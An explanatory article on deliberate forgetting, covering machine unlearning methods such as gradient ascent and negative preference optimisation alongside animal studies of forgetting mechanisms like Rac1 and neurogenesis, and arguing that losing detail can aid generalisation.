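# Deliberate forgetting as a tool for better generalisation and safer values

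## Accidental forgetting, deliberate forgetting and unlearning

Deliberate forgetting means intentionally weakening or removing something that a brain or an artificial intelligence (AI) model has learned. AI developers mostly want it for removing unwanted material, such as a private record, a copyrighted novel or advice on building weapons. A more hopeful reason is that a learner may perform better after losing some of what it has learned. Brains discard much of what they could keep, and experiments on flies and rodents suggest that this helps the animals adapt when the world changes. Trained models also hold plenty that they could perhaps do without, such as memorised examples, cues that worked only in training, outdated facts and habits, and slightly wrong goals. Removing these might help models cope better with new situations and give them safer values. But the forgotten material might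 come back, or useful knowledge or good values might disappear along with it.

### What a network stores

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. During training, the network turns an example into an output, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right one, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, produces nearly everything the model can do when it is repeated over an enormous number of examples. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an image model's early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, though no programmer wrote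 these abilities in.

Removing a fact from a model is hard because the fact is rarely stored in one place. Learning spreads across the weights, and a single weight can help with many unrelated tasks. A model has no equivalent of the database row that a clerk can delete to remove a customer.

The aim of training is generalisation, meaning good performance on examples outside the training data. A spam filter generalises if it catches a scam written this morning. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A model is overfitting when further training keeps improving its results on the training data but makes its results on new data worse. An overfitted spam filter might flag every junk message in its training set but miss half of the junk sent today.

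Memorisation means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a cat picture that carries the label "chair". A network can learn to answer "chair" for that picture, but it would not do so without having trained on it. A score from earlier work by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman measures the effect:

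memorisation of an example = Pr(model gives its label, trained with it) − Pr(model gives its label, trained without it)

The probabilities are calculated over many training runs, because each involves chance. If 95% of networks trained on the cat picture answer "chair", and 1% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.94. An ordinary cat picture labelled "cat" scores near zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other cat pictures in the data.

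A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. A classifier whose training photographs show ducks only on ponds may rely on the water and misclassify a duck on a lawn. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If every training level of a video game has its coin at the far right, an agent may learn to head right, and will later run skilfully past a coin placed elsewhere. Neither fault necessarily produces a generalisation gap, because the model will still do very well on new photographs of ducks on ponds or new levels with the coin at the right. A good score on held-out data from the same source is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right thing.

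### Catastrophic and deliberate forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the unintended loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the single-digit sums that involve adding one, then the sums that involve adding two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer do the ones. In a companion experiment with word lists, the network learned both lists without trouble when trained on them together. The forgetting came from training in sequence, because the new training overwrote weights that the earlier learning depended on.

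Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, distinguish this "detrimental" forgetting from "selective" forgetting, which drops irrelevant or noisy information. They credit selective forgetting with improving generalisation and adaptability. The distinction is less firm than the labels suggest, because both kinds change shared weights. Forgetting is deliberate when someone has chosen what to remove, but it is selective only if they also protect everything else.

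### Where the idea came from

The idea that forgetting is useful is much older than computers. The American psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that in practical thinking forgetting is "as important a function as recollecting". He argued that a person who remembered everything would usually be as badly off as one who remembered nothing, since recalling a period would take as long as living through it.

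Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in *The function of dream sleep* (1983) that "we dream in order to forget". A network that stores many associations in the same connections can become overloaded. It may then produce far-fetched associations, settle into the same few states whatever the input, or respond to signals that should leave it quiet. Crick and Mitchison nicknamed these failures fantasy, obsession and hallucination. They suggested that the brain clears out the faulty patterns during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. The brain is then largely cut off from its senses and muscles, and the brain stem stimulates the cortex more or less at random, which sets off the faulty patterns. "Reverse learning" then weakens the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, that ordinary learning would have strengthened.

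Their evidence about sleep was circumstantial. Animals that miss REM sleep usually take extra on later nights, and human newborns may have as much as eight hours of it a day. The evidence from artificial networks was more direct. In the same 1983 issue of *Nature*, John Hopfield and his colleagues, who had arrived at the idea independently, reported simulations of reverse learning in a very idealised network. Taking something out of the network improved what remained. The stored memories became more equally easy to reach, and most of the spurious ones were suppressed. Crick and Mitchison repeated the simulations, using several hundred very small steps, and confirmed the general result, but granted that more realistic networks might behave differently.

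Hopfield's group called the procedure "unlearning". In 2015, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* used the word for a different purpose, removing the effects of chosen data from a trained system. Data-deletion law was much of the motive. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. But deleting a person's record does not change a model that has already trained on it. Cao and Yang also wanted to remove data planted by attackers, as well as ordinary noise. For example, one member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search.

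Their method builds the model from a small number of running totals over the training data. To forget an example, the system subtracts that example's share from each total and recomputes the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Deep networks have no such totals. Each training step starts from weights shaped by every earlier step, so there is no simple way to subtract one example's share.

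### Untraining and unlearning

Researchers later used "unlearning" for tasks such as deleting personal data, erasing an artist's style and removing knowledge of biological weapons. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word now covers two different problems. Untraining removes the effect of training on particular examples, while unlearning removes a whole behaviour or concept that those examples only partly represent. In both cases, the developer starts with a forget set (the examples whose effect should be removed) and usually has a retain set (the examples on which behaviour should stay the same).

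The paper illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning with a training set of simple shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set holds two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model gets the star wrong because few other stars remain in the data to learn from, but it still gets both circles right because several other circles remain. After perfect unlearning of the behaviour "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still gets all other shapes right.

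For both problems the ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. What differs is how much the developer leaves out. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set and S-full for all the examples in D that show the behaviour. The reference for untraining is a model trained on D without S, and the reference for unlearning is a model trained on D without S-full. Two runs of the same training rarely end with identical weights, so the formal comparison is between probabilities. A common standard requires, for every set R of possible models,

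Pr(retrained model is in R) ≤ exp(ε) · Pr(edited model is in R) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the edited model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. Larger values allow more slack.

On this definition, a perfectly untrained model can still answer questions about the forgotten material if it could have worked out the answers from the rest of the data. If the model never memorised the forget set, it needs almost no untraining. That may satisfy a person who wants their own data deleted, but it is useless to a developer who wants a model to stop explaining how to make a bomb. Untraining methods also do not transfer reliably to unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining algorithms failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corruption. In other cases, forgetting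 spreads beyond the examples in the forget set. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026), making an image classifier forget tigers in sketches also made it forget tigers in photographs, clip art and paintings. This is a success for unlearning, but it is damage if somebody wanted only the sketches gone.

Untraining suits memorised examples, while shortcuts, habits and wrongly generalised goals call for unlearning, because nobody can list every example that taught them. For goals, it is somewhat unclear even what the reference model would be. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours that come from an identifiable part of the training data. They exclude general capabilities such as detecting edges in images, which many different examples may teach. A goal could easily be more like edge detection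 than like circles, and so fall outside the definition.

The terminology has not settled. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of examples (untraining), and would use words such as suppression, editing or alignment for the rest. Their practical concern is that many evaluations count a model as having forgotten when it stops giving the expected answer. A model that refuses every question passes that test, whereas a model properly retrained without those examples would often still give a partly correct answer. Outputs alone often cannot show whether information has been removed or only suppressed, meaning that it remains in the model but no longer affects the output. One check is a relearning test, in which researchers briefly retrain the model and see whether the forgotten material returns faster than a model would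 learn it for the first time.

Sometimes no method can reach the retrained reference from the trained model and the forget set alone. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different datasets can produce the same model and yet require very different results after the same deletion. Suppose a model stores only the largest number in its training data. It stores 9 whether it was trained on 1, 5 and 9 or on 1, 8 and 9. If the 9 is deleted, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the stored 9 is not enough to tell which. So even if models benefit from discarding detail, a later deletion may need the detail they discarded.

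Matching the reference also does not show that a model is better off. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for forgetting that aims to improve learning or adaptation. Xu, Du and colleagues insist that evidence of such benefits is separate from evidence that a target has been removed.

### The retain-plus-forget objective

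Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so developers usually adjust the weights they already have. Most methods that do this by optimisation minimise some version of

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) + λ · L_forget(θ)

where θ stands for all the model's weights. The retain loss is the ordinary loss on the retain set. It rises whenever the model gets worse at what it should keep, and so holds the rest of the model in place. The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the unwanted answers. The number λ sets the balance: a high value forgets harder and risks more damage, while a low one may leave the target largely intact. Xu and colleagues write the objective with a separate weight on each term and an optional penalty for straying far from the original weights.

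The simplest forget term is training run backwards. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an answer in the forget set. Ordinary training lowers −log p, the loss on that answer. Gradient ascent raises it, which amounts to setting

L_forget = log p

averaged over the forget set. If descent put the material in, the reasoning goes, ascent should take it out. The trouble is that log p has no floor. It is −4.6 when p is one in a hundred and −13.8 when p is one in a million, and the algorithm can always go lower by making the answer still less likely, long after the model has stopped giving it.

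In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result of unlearning by gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They show that in a simple classifier, the updates to the weights do not shrink once the model has forgotten the answer. Each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. These updates can also damage the model's other abilities, which depend on the same weights. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent by itself on a language model, its general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

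Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a way of training models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats every answer in the forget set as a rejected one. It penalises that answer relative to the original model. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number that the developer picks, then

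L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ)

again averaged over the forget set. However small p becomes, this cannot fall below zero. The push on the weights is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2pᵝ / (pᵝ + p₀ᵝ). At the start p equals p₀, the factor is 1, and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With β at 1, by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was, the factor is about 0.02 and the pushing has almost stopped. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

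They compared the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train one model on all of them and a reference copy without the ones to be forgotten. The model was Llama 2 7B, which is small and now old. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent came closest to the reference at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. When the task was to forget 10%, only NPO with a retain loss produced a model that was statistically indistinguishable from the reference on the forget set and kept most of its general ability.

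The retain loss also helped with forgetting. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to the reference on the forget set, but raising it to 5 undid some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the particular fact, so the model replies in a fluent sentence with the wrong details, much as a model never trained on text about the author would.

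Bounding the loss does not determine what the model forgets. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss later experiments in which models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the target text but paraphrased it instead, because the probability removed from one wording had moved to others with the same meaning. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the developer wanted untraining or unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues consider it an open question whether NPO is suited to untraining or to unlearning.

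## How animals forget, and how forgetting helps them adapt

Brains store memories largely as changes in the strength of synapses, much as a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. Beg, Aalilil and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, list the traditional explanations of forgetting, which all make it sound like a misfortune: memories decay, they interfere with one another, or they survive but the person cannot retrieve them. Since about 2010, though, biologists have found that blocking a single protein can make an animal remember for longer and boosting it can make the animal forget sooner, so brains evidently have machinery for weakening memories.

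Animals do not choose to forget, but experimenters can block or boost the mechanisms that cause forgetting to test what it is good for. If forgetting helps animals adapt, an animal that forgets too little should struggle when its environment changes. The usual test is reversal learning, in which an animal learns a rule and then has to learn the opposite rule.

### Removing receptors from synapses

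A neuron signals to the next one by releasing a chemical, most often glutamate, which acts on receptor proteins across the synapse. AMPA receptors respond fastest. Learning brings more of them to the synapse, so the same amount of glutamate has a bigger effect. Forgetting can remove these receptors. Calcium flows into the receiving neuron, partly through another glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor, and activates the enzyme calcineurin. The neuron's outer membrane then folds inward around some of the AMPA receptors and carries them into the cell, where glutamate cannot reach them, so the synapse weakens.

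Blocking these steps preserves memories. *Forgetting of long-term memory requires activation of NMDA receptors* (2016) reports that blocking any one of NMDA receptors, calcium channels or calcineurin between learning and the test prevented the forgetting that normally comes with time. One of the drugs used was memantine, which doctors prescribe for Alzheimer's disease. According to the University of Edinburgh's *How do we forget*, Oliver Hardt's group blocked the removal of AMPA receptors directly and extended the natural lifetime of several kinds of long-term memory. By contrast, *Cationic peptides erase memories by removing synaptic AMPA receptors through endophilin-mediated endocytosis* (Stokes, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes small, positively charged molecules that erase memories by driving these receptors out of synapses.

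An animal that fails to remove AMPA receptors tends to keep its old habits. Godek recounts an experiment by Awasthi and colleagues on mice that lacked synaptotagmin-3, a protein involved in removing these receptors. The mice learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool of water as well as normal mice did, but after the experimenters moved the platform, the mutants swam back to the old position more often. Because they had learned the first position normally, a general learning problem is unlikely. But a mouse that has lacked a protein since conception may differ from other mice in many ways, so experiments that intervene only after learning are more convincing.

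### Dopamine and Rac1 in fruit flies

A fruit fly can learn in under a minute to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock, and biologists can watch the neurons that change. The smell activates a small set of cells in the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that handles memories of smells. These cells connect to output neurons, some of which favour approaching a smell and others avoiding it. The shock makes other neurons release dopamine, which weakens the connection from the active cells to an approach neuron, so the fly avoids the smell.

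*Rac1 Impairs Forgetting-Induced Cellular Plasticity in Mushroom Body Output Neurons* (Cervantes-Sandoval, Davis and Berry, 2020) describes a model in which the same dopamine neurons that help a fly learn a lesson later undo it. They keep releasing dopamine after the lesson, a lot while the fly is moving and little while it rests. This dopamine acts on a receptor called DAMB, which flies barely need for learning but do need to forget at the normal rate. Stimulating the dopamine neurons after a lesson weakens the learned response. Inside the cell, a protein called Scribble holds together the next proteins in the pathway, including Rac1, which acts as a switch, and cofilin, which breaks down the filaments that give synapses their shape.

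Yichun Shuai, Yi Zhong and colleagues identified Rac1's role in forgetting in 2010. They had been searching for mutant flies with unusually good early memory, and the genes they found were repeatedly linked to Rac1. According to Alzforum's *Rac Your Brain to Forget?*, blocking Rac1 in mushroom-body neurons made a memory that normally fades within a few hours last longer, in some cases for days. Increasing Rac1 activity sped up forgetting. Neither change affected how well the flies learned. In ordinary flies, Rac1 became active after training, as the memory faded. Repeated training, which produces longer-lasting memories, lowered its activity.

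In the reversal test, experimenters shocked the flies with one smell but not another, then swapped the two. Flies with blocked Rac1 did worse after the swap, and flies with overactive Rac1 did better. But there was a trade-off, as Scientific American's *Not merely slipping away* describes: the flies with blocked Rac1 did better on the original lesson for longer. *Inability to activate Rac1-dependent forgetting contributes to behavioral inflexibility* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2016) linked the same failure to adapt to genes that raise the risk of autism in humans. Flies with a fault in any of five such genes did not activate Rac1 properly, and new learning displaced less of what they already knew. These mutations affect much else in a fly's brain, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from blocking Rac1 itself in chosen neurons.

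Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues looked for the physical trace of the memory. They fixed a fly's head under a microscope, opened a small window in it and recorded one output neuron before and after training, which paired 20 seconds of a smell with four shocks. Five minutes later the neuron had almost stopped responding to that smell, but after 15 minutes its response no longer differed significantly from the level before training. The response returned sooner when the fly received twelve extra shocks soon after training, or a reversal lesson. When the researchers blocked Rac1, training reduced the response just as much, but the response recovered less over the next half hour.

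The researchers conclude that some forgetting erases the change that learning made. The evidence comes from seven or eight flies per comparison and a single type of neuron, which they chose because its memories are especially short-lived. Blocking Rac1 also slightly weakened the response to a smell that had never come with a shock. In this neuron, reversal training cancelled the old trace without leaving a new one, whereas earlier work on another output neuron found both effects.

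Rac1's effect on the shape of a synapse is less clear. Active Rac1 switches on an enzyme called PAK, which switches on a second enzyme, LIMK, which switches off cofilin. Cofilin breaks down filaments of a protein called actin. Flies with permanently active cofilin forget slowly, just as flies with blocked Rac1 do, so the order of the steps is probably right. But by switching off cofilin, Rac1 should lead to more actin, and in mammals the growth of actin usually goes with stronger synapses and lasting memories. Ronald Davis raised this problem in a commentary on the 2010 results.

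Synapses seem to shrink when mice forget. O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) found in *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* that neurons belonging to a forgotten memory had fewer and smaller spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit. In separate experiments, they gave mice a Rac1 inhibitor, which prevented forgetting, or a Rac1 activator, which sped it up. But they measured spines in mice that had received neither drug, so the measurements do not establish that Rac1 caused the shrinkage.

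Rac1 also does much more than control forgetting, so the fly results don't show that raising its activity would make any brain more flexible. Synapses need it in order to strengthen, and *An Intellectual Disability-Related Missense Mutation in Rac1 Prevents LTP Induction* reviews evidence that both too little and too much Rac1 activity can contribute to autism and intellectual disability. Defects in the same gene can even have opposite effects on Rac1 in flies and mice. One of the five genes in the fly work was Fmr1, which is silenced in people with fragile X syndrome. Flies with a faulty Fmr1 activate Rac1 too little, but mice without the gene have too much active Rac1, according to *Roles of Rac1-Dependent Intrinsic Forgetting in Memory-Related Brain Disorders* (2023).

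### New neurons in old circuits

In mice, new neurons form throughout life in part of the hippocampus, a brain region that handles memories of places and events. This process is called neurogenesis. Over several weeks, each new neuron grows connections into the existing circuit. These connections change the pathways through which a familiar cue used to revive an old memory, so the cue becomes less likely to revive it.

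The most thorough test of whether such forgetting is useful comes from *Neurogenesis-mediated forgetting minimizes proactive interference* (Epp, Silva Mera and colleagues, 2016). Proactive interference occurs when an old memory gets in the way of learning something new. Forty-eight mice spent five days learning to find a platform hidden beneath the surface of a pool. Half of them then had a running wheel in their cage for four weeks. Running greatly increases neurogenesis, and these mice ran an average of 4.7 kilometres a day. Back in the pool, the runners focused their search less on the platform's old position than the sedentary mice did. When the platform was moved to the opposite quarter of the pool, the runners learned its new position faster, but the sedentary mice caught up within the five days of retraining. Mice that remembered the old position better tended to have more trouble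 learning the new one, although the correlation was weak (−0.33).

Running changes a mouse's body and brain in many ways, so Epp and colleagues repeated the experiment with 74 mice, some of which carried a gene that let a drug in their food kill the dividing cells that produce new neurons. In runners with this gene, the drug kept neurogenesis down to the level of ordinary sedentary mice, and these runners did not forget the old position or learn the new one any faster. In a third experiment, with 24 mice and no wheels, the drug reduced neurogenesis below normal for six weeks. This preserved the old memory and made the mice slower to find the platform once it had moved. Across the experiments, mice with more neurogenesis forgot more of the old position and learned the new one faster. The changes in neurogenesis all came after the mice had learned the first position, which rules out differences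 in that original learning as the explanation.

The same pattern appeared in a task with smells. Mice earned a chocolate sprinkle by digging in coffee-scented bedding in one box and cinnamon-scented bedding in another. After four weeks with a running wheel, mice with normal neurogenesis remembered the pairings less well than sedentary mice did, but learned the reverse pairings faster. Mice with stronger memories of the old pairings tended to relearn more slowly (correlation −0.51).

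As a control, after the four weeks Epp and colleagues had some mice learn the reversed pairings and others learn a new pair of smells, ginger and oregano, in two new boxes. Runners learned the reversal faster than sedentary mice, but they learned the new pairs no faster. If new neurons had simply made the mice better learners, the runners should have learned the new pairs faster too. They had an advantage only when the old memory was wrong, as one would expect if forgetting helped. Running before any training did not speed up the smell tasks either, though it did help in the pool. Each condition had only six sedentary mice and eight runners, so the control could have missed a modest general benefit.

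On this evidence, forgetting helps an animal when what it knows has become wrong, and otherwise may just be a loss. Too much forgetting is harmful. *Remote spatial memory deficits in mouse models of neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) describes five mutant strains of mice in which this part of the hippocampus stays immature. Four weeks after training in a maze, all five strains remembered the target's position poorly, including the mice that had learned it well.

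Scott, Terstege and colleagues (2021), in *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat*, extended the link between new neurons and forgetting to rats, although Jonathan Epp led that work as well. One result from O'Leary and colleagues fits this link less well. They housed mice in large cages with tunnels, Lego bricks and a running wheel, both before and after the mice learned to recognise an object. This raised neurogenesis, yet the mice remembered the object for longer than mice in plain cages did. O'Leary and colleagues suggest that the toys reminded the mice that objects were still worth remembering. That is plausible, but they did not test this explanation separately from the general benefits of a richer cage. At the least, the result shows that new neurons do not always cause forgetting.

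It is also uncertain how much of this applies to people. In 2018 Shawn Sorrells and colleagues reported that they found no young neurons in the adult human hippocampus, while Maura Boldrini and colleagues reported that new neurons keep forming there into old age. Researchers still disagree about how many form. The tasks given to animals are simple too. A platform moves to the other side of a pool, or two smells trade places, and the animal knows within a few trials that the old answer has failed. People and AI models usually face messier changes, in which some of what they know stays true. Reversal tests don't measure whether forgetting the details of past experiences helps an animal in new situations, the benefit that Blake Richards and Paul Frankland have compared to avoiding overfitting.

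### Forgetting what gets in the way

New neurons rewire a circuit regardless of which of its memories are out of date. A more selective kind of forgetting occurs when an animal remembers something. In people, recalling one memory can make related memories harder to recall later, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Bekinschtein, Weisstaub and colleagues found the same effect in rats (*A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain*, 2018).

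Their experiments relied on rats' preference for exploring new things. Twelve rats explored object A and then object B in the same arena. Half an hour later, they began three practice sessions. In each session, they met A again beside an object they knew from a different arena. They spent more time on the out-of-place object, which suggests they remembered meeting A in this arena. After another half hour, the researchers put B beside a new object. A rat that remembers B should prefer the new object, but these rats explored both equally, as if B were also new. The same rats recognised objects normally in two control conditions, one where they spent the practice period in their home cages and one where they explored pairs of other objects in the arena. So neither the passage of time nor exploring other objects explains why they forgot B.

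Bekinschtein and colleagues think that the arena reminds a rat of both A and B, and that the brain suppresses B in order to retrieve A. Practice might instead have made the memory of A so strong that it blocked the others. To test this, they let rats explore another object after the practice sessions. A dominant memory of A should have blocked the memory of that object too, but the rats recognised it normally. In another experiment, rats that had met B in two arenas forgot it in both, even though they had practised in only one. This suggests that practice weakened the memory of B itself and not just its link to one arena.

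The suppression depends on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that also helps hold back habitual actions. When the researchers silenced part of it with a drug during practice, the rats still remembered B a day later, after the drug had worn off. Counts of a protein that marks recently active neurons showed that the region was active during the early practice sessions but not the last, probably because B had stopped competing by then and retrieving A took less effort. Rats that did better during practice also forgot B more thoroughly, with a correlation of −0.40 between practice performance and later memory of B across five experiments. This forgetting appeared in 88% of the 63 rats in those experiments and was just as strong a day later.

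The evidence from people is similar. Beg and colleagues reviewed 65 human studies, including one in which stimulating the right side of the prefrontal cortex completely removed retrieval-induced forgetting. The benefit to the rats is less direct than in the reversal experiments, since the rules stayed the same, but they could more easily retrieve the memory they were using. The experiments also suggest how a brain could choose what to forget without anyone labelling the unwanted memories, because a memory becomes a target by competing with one the animal needs.

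### Whether a forgotten memory is gone

An animal may fail to show a memory because the trace has disappeared or because nothing brings it back. The fly recordings suggest that some traces disappear. O'Leary and colleagues found good evidence in mice that a trace can remain without being retrieved.

In one experiment, mice explored a pair of identical objects for ten minutes. A day later they preferred a new object to the familiar one, but after two weeks they no longer did. The researchers had used a virus to label the neurons that were active during learning and make them sensitive to light. Such neurons form the engram, the physical trace of a memory. After two weeks, fewer of them became active again during the test. But when the researchers shone light on them for three minutes just before the test, the mice preferred the new object again.

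A natural reminder also worked. Five mice that spent five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test recognised them, while 11 mice without the reminder did not. For mice new to the objects, five minutes was too short to form a memory that lasted even an hour. The reminder must therefore have revived a memory that was still there, although five mice is a small group. Relearning tests on AI models use the same logic.

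The researchers also sped up forgetting by repeatedly returning mice to the arena with no objects in it. Silencing the engram during these visits prevented the effect, so the memory apparently had to be active for the empty arena to weaken it. The researchers admit that the mice might instead have remembered the object and been curious about its return, since these mice explored both objects more than the control group did.

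O'Leary and colleagues explain their results with a standard model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model. In simplified form,

new strength = old strength + α · (outcome − old strength)

where the strength is that of the link between the arena and the object, the outcome is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent, and α is the learning rate. Each time the mouse expects the object and does not find it, the link weakens. For mice in plain cages, the best-fitting α for such disappointments was 0.07, which would leave 48% of the original strength after ten of them. For mice on the Rac1 inhibitor it was 0.01, which would leave 90%. The model accounts for the pattern neatly, but the researchers fitted these rates to the behaviour they wanted to explain and compared the model only with one that assumed random forgetting.

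The model builds on a 2022 theory by Tomás Ryan and Paul Frankland. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Why do we forget?* (2022), they see forgetting as a form of learning, in which the brain makes a memory easier or harder to reach depending on how useful it seems in the current surroundings. Ryan compares a forgotten memory to the contents of a safe whose owner has lost the code. Frankland accepts that brains forget in several ways but thinks they all make the engram harder to reach. Both have a stake in the experiments, since Ryan led the work with O'Leary and Frankland led the work with Epp.

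Other findings also suggest that forgotten memories can survive. In *Mechanisms of critical period in the hippocampus underlie object location learning*, infant rats quickly forgot where an object had been, but a reminder later in life brought the memory back. It is harder to show that a whole memory survives, because a mouse needs only a faint sense of familiarity to prefer a new object. The loss of spines suggests that part of the memory may be gone. The fly recordings, in contrast, could overstate how much is lost, because a trace that has vanished from one neuron may persist in another.

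A mouse can learn the platform's new position whether the old memory is gone or is still stored but not recalled, so the difference may hardly matter for a single reversal. It matters more for what the mouse learns next. Li, Li and Zhou (2020), in *Memory Traces Diminished by Exercise Affect New Learning as Proactive Facilitation*, asked whether running erases a memory of the water maze or removes only the details of the place and leaves the strategy for finding a platform. They compared mice that had trained in the maze with mice that had not, and concluded that even the weakened traces made new learning easier.

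## Why losing detail can improve predictions

The reversal experiments suggest that forgetting helps an animal whose old knowledge has become wrong. Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, argue more broadly that memory exists to guide decisions, and that a complete record of the past is often a poor guide. They propose that forgetting discards information that has gone stale as the world changes, and that it stops the learner from relying on the quirks of particular events, since chance shapes much of what happens. They doubt that brains forget mainly to save space. A human brain has some 80 to 90 billion neurons, and by an estimate they cite, a tenth of these could store about a billion separate memories, far more than most people seem to keep.

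### Discounting old evidence

A small calculation shows the first benefit. Suppose a gambler's machine pays out 20 times in a row and then stops paying. If the gambler estimates the chance of winning by averaging all the results so far, the estimate after k losses is

20 / (20 + k)

and it takes 20 losses to bring this down to one half. After 1,000 wins, it would take 1,000 losses.

Now suppose the gambler multiplies the weight of all earlier results by 0.9 before adding each new result at full weight. After 20 wins, the wins have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹, or about 8.78. Six losses later, this has shrunk to 8.78 × 0.9⁶, about 4.67, while the losses weigh 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵, about 4.69, so the estimate is just below one half. Even after 1,000 wins, seven losses would bring the estimate below one half, because the oldest wins count for almost nothing.

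The drawback is noise, because an average that gives most of its weight to recent results is only as reliable as a plain average of a few results. That equivalent number of results, called the "effective observations", is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With a factor of 0.9, this number never exceeds 19. If the machine really pays out half the time and never changes, the gambler's estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, however long the game lasts. A plain average would typically be off by 1.6 points after 1,000 plays and would keep improving.

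| Weight kept per trial | Losses needed to reach one half or less after 20 wins | Maximum effective observations | Typical long-run error on a steady 50% machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 20 | no limit | shrinks towards zero |
| 0.99 | 17 | 199 | 3.5 points |
| 0.9 | 6 | 19 | 11 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 29 points |

The best rate of forgetting depends on how often the world changes. Richards and Frankland describe a 2014 model of fly learning by Brea and colleagues, in which gradual forgetting earned the most reward when the link between actions and outcomes kept changing. The best rate was higher when the link changed more often.

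A learner can also forget at two speeds. In a task that Fusi and colleagues modelled in 2007, monkeys learned to respond to each picture by moving left or right, and the correct responses occasionally swapped. The model that best matched the monkeys' behaviour had fast synapses, which quickly lost the old rule after a swap, and slow ones, which recorded how often each response had been correct over the long run.

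Discounting by age is crude, though, because it discounts an old fact that is still true as quickly as one that has become false, unless new experience keeps confirming the true one.

### Detail as a source of error

Richards and Frankland's second argument is about overfitting, which they compare to remembering the exact pattern on every football one has seen. It is more useful to remember that footballs are usually made of interlocking pentagons and hexagons, because the next football will probably fit that description too.

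Engineers have several ways to keep a network from overfitting, and Richards and Frankland see the closest parallel to forgetting in weight decay. It adds a penalty for large weights to the ordinary loss L:

L + (λ/2) · Σw²

The sum runs over all the weights w, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. In gradient descent with step size η, the penalty multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, a number slightly below one, much as the gambler multiplies old evidence by 0.9. Training keeps restoring a connection that helps with many examples, while one that helps with a single odd example gets little reinforcement and fades.

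Richards and Frankland compare weight decay to the removal of AMPA receptors from synapses. They also liken deleting a network's connections to the shrinking of spines, and random noise in its connections to the rewiring that new neurons cause. But weight decay resists memorisation throughout training, whereas deliberate forgetting has to undo what an AI model has already learned. The success of weight decay therefore does not show that removing detail afterwards would work as well.

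The direct evidence is also weaker for generalisation than for flexibility, which the reversal experiments tested. For generalisation, Richards and Frankland rely mainly on a 2016 experiment by Migues and colleagues. Rats shocked in one box at first fear only that box, but later they also fear a different one. When Migues and colleagues blocked the removal of AMPA receptors, the fear did not spread to the second box.

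This fits the theory, but a rat that fears a harmless box has not made a better prediction and may just be confusing the two boxes. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022), in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, add that it is hard to tell whether the treatment worked by reducing forgetting or through some other effect on the brain.

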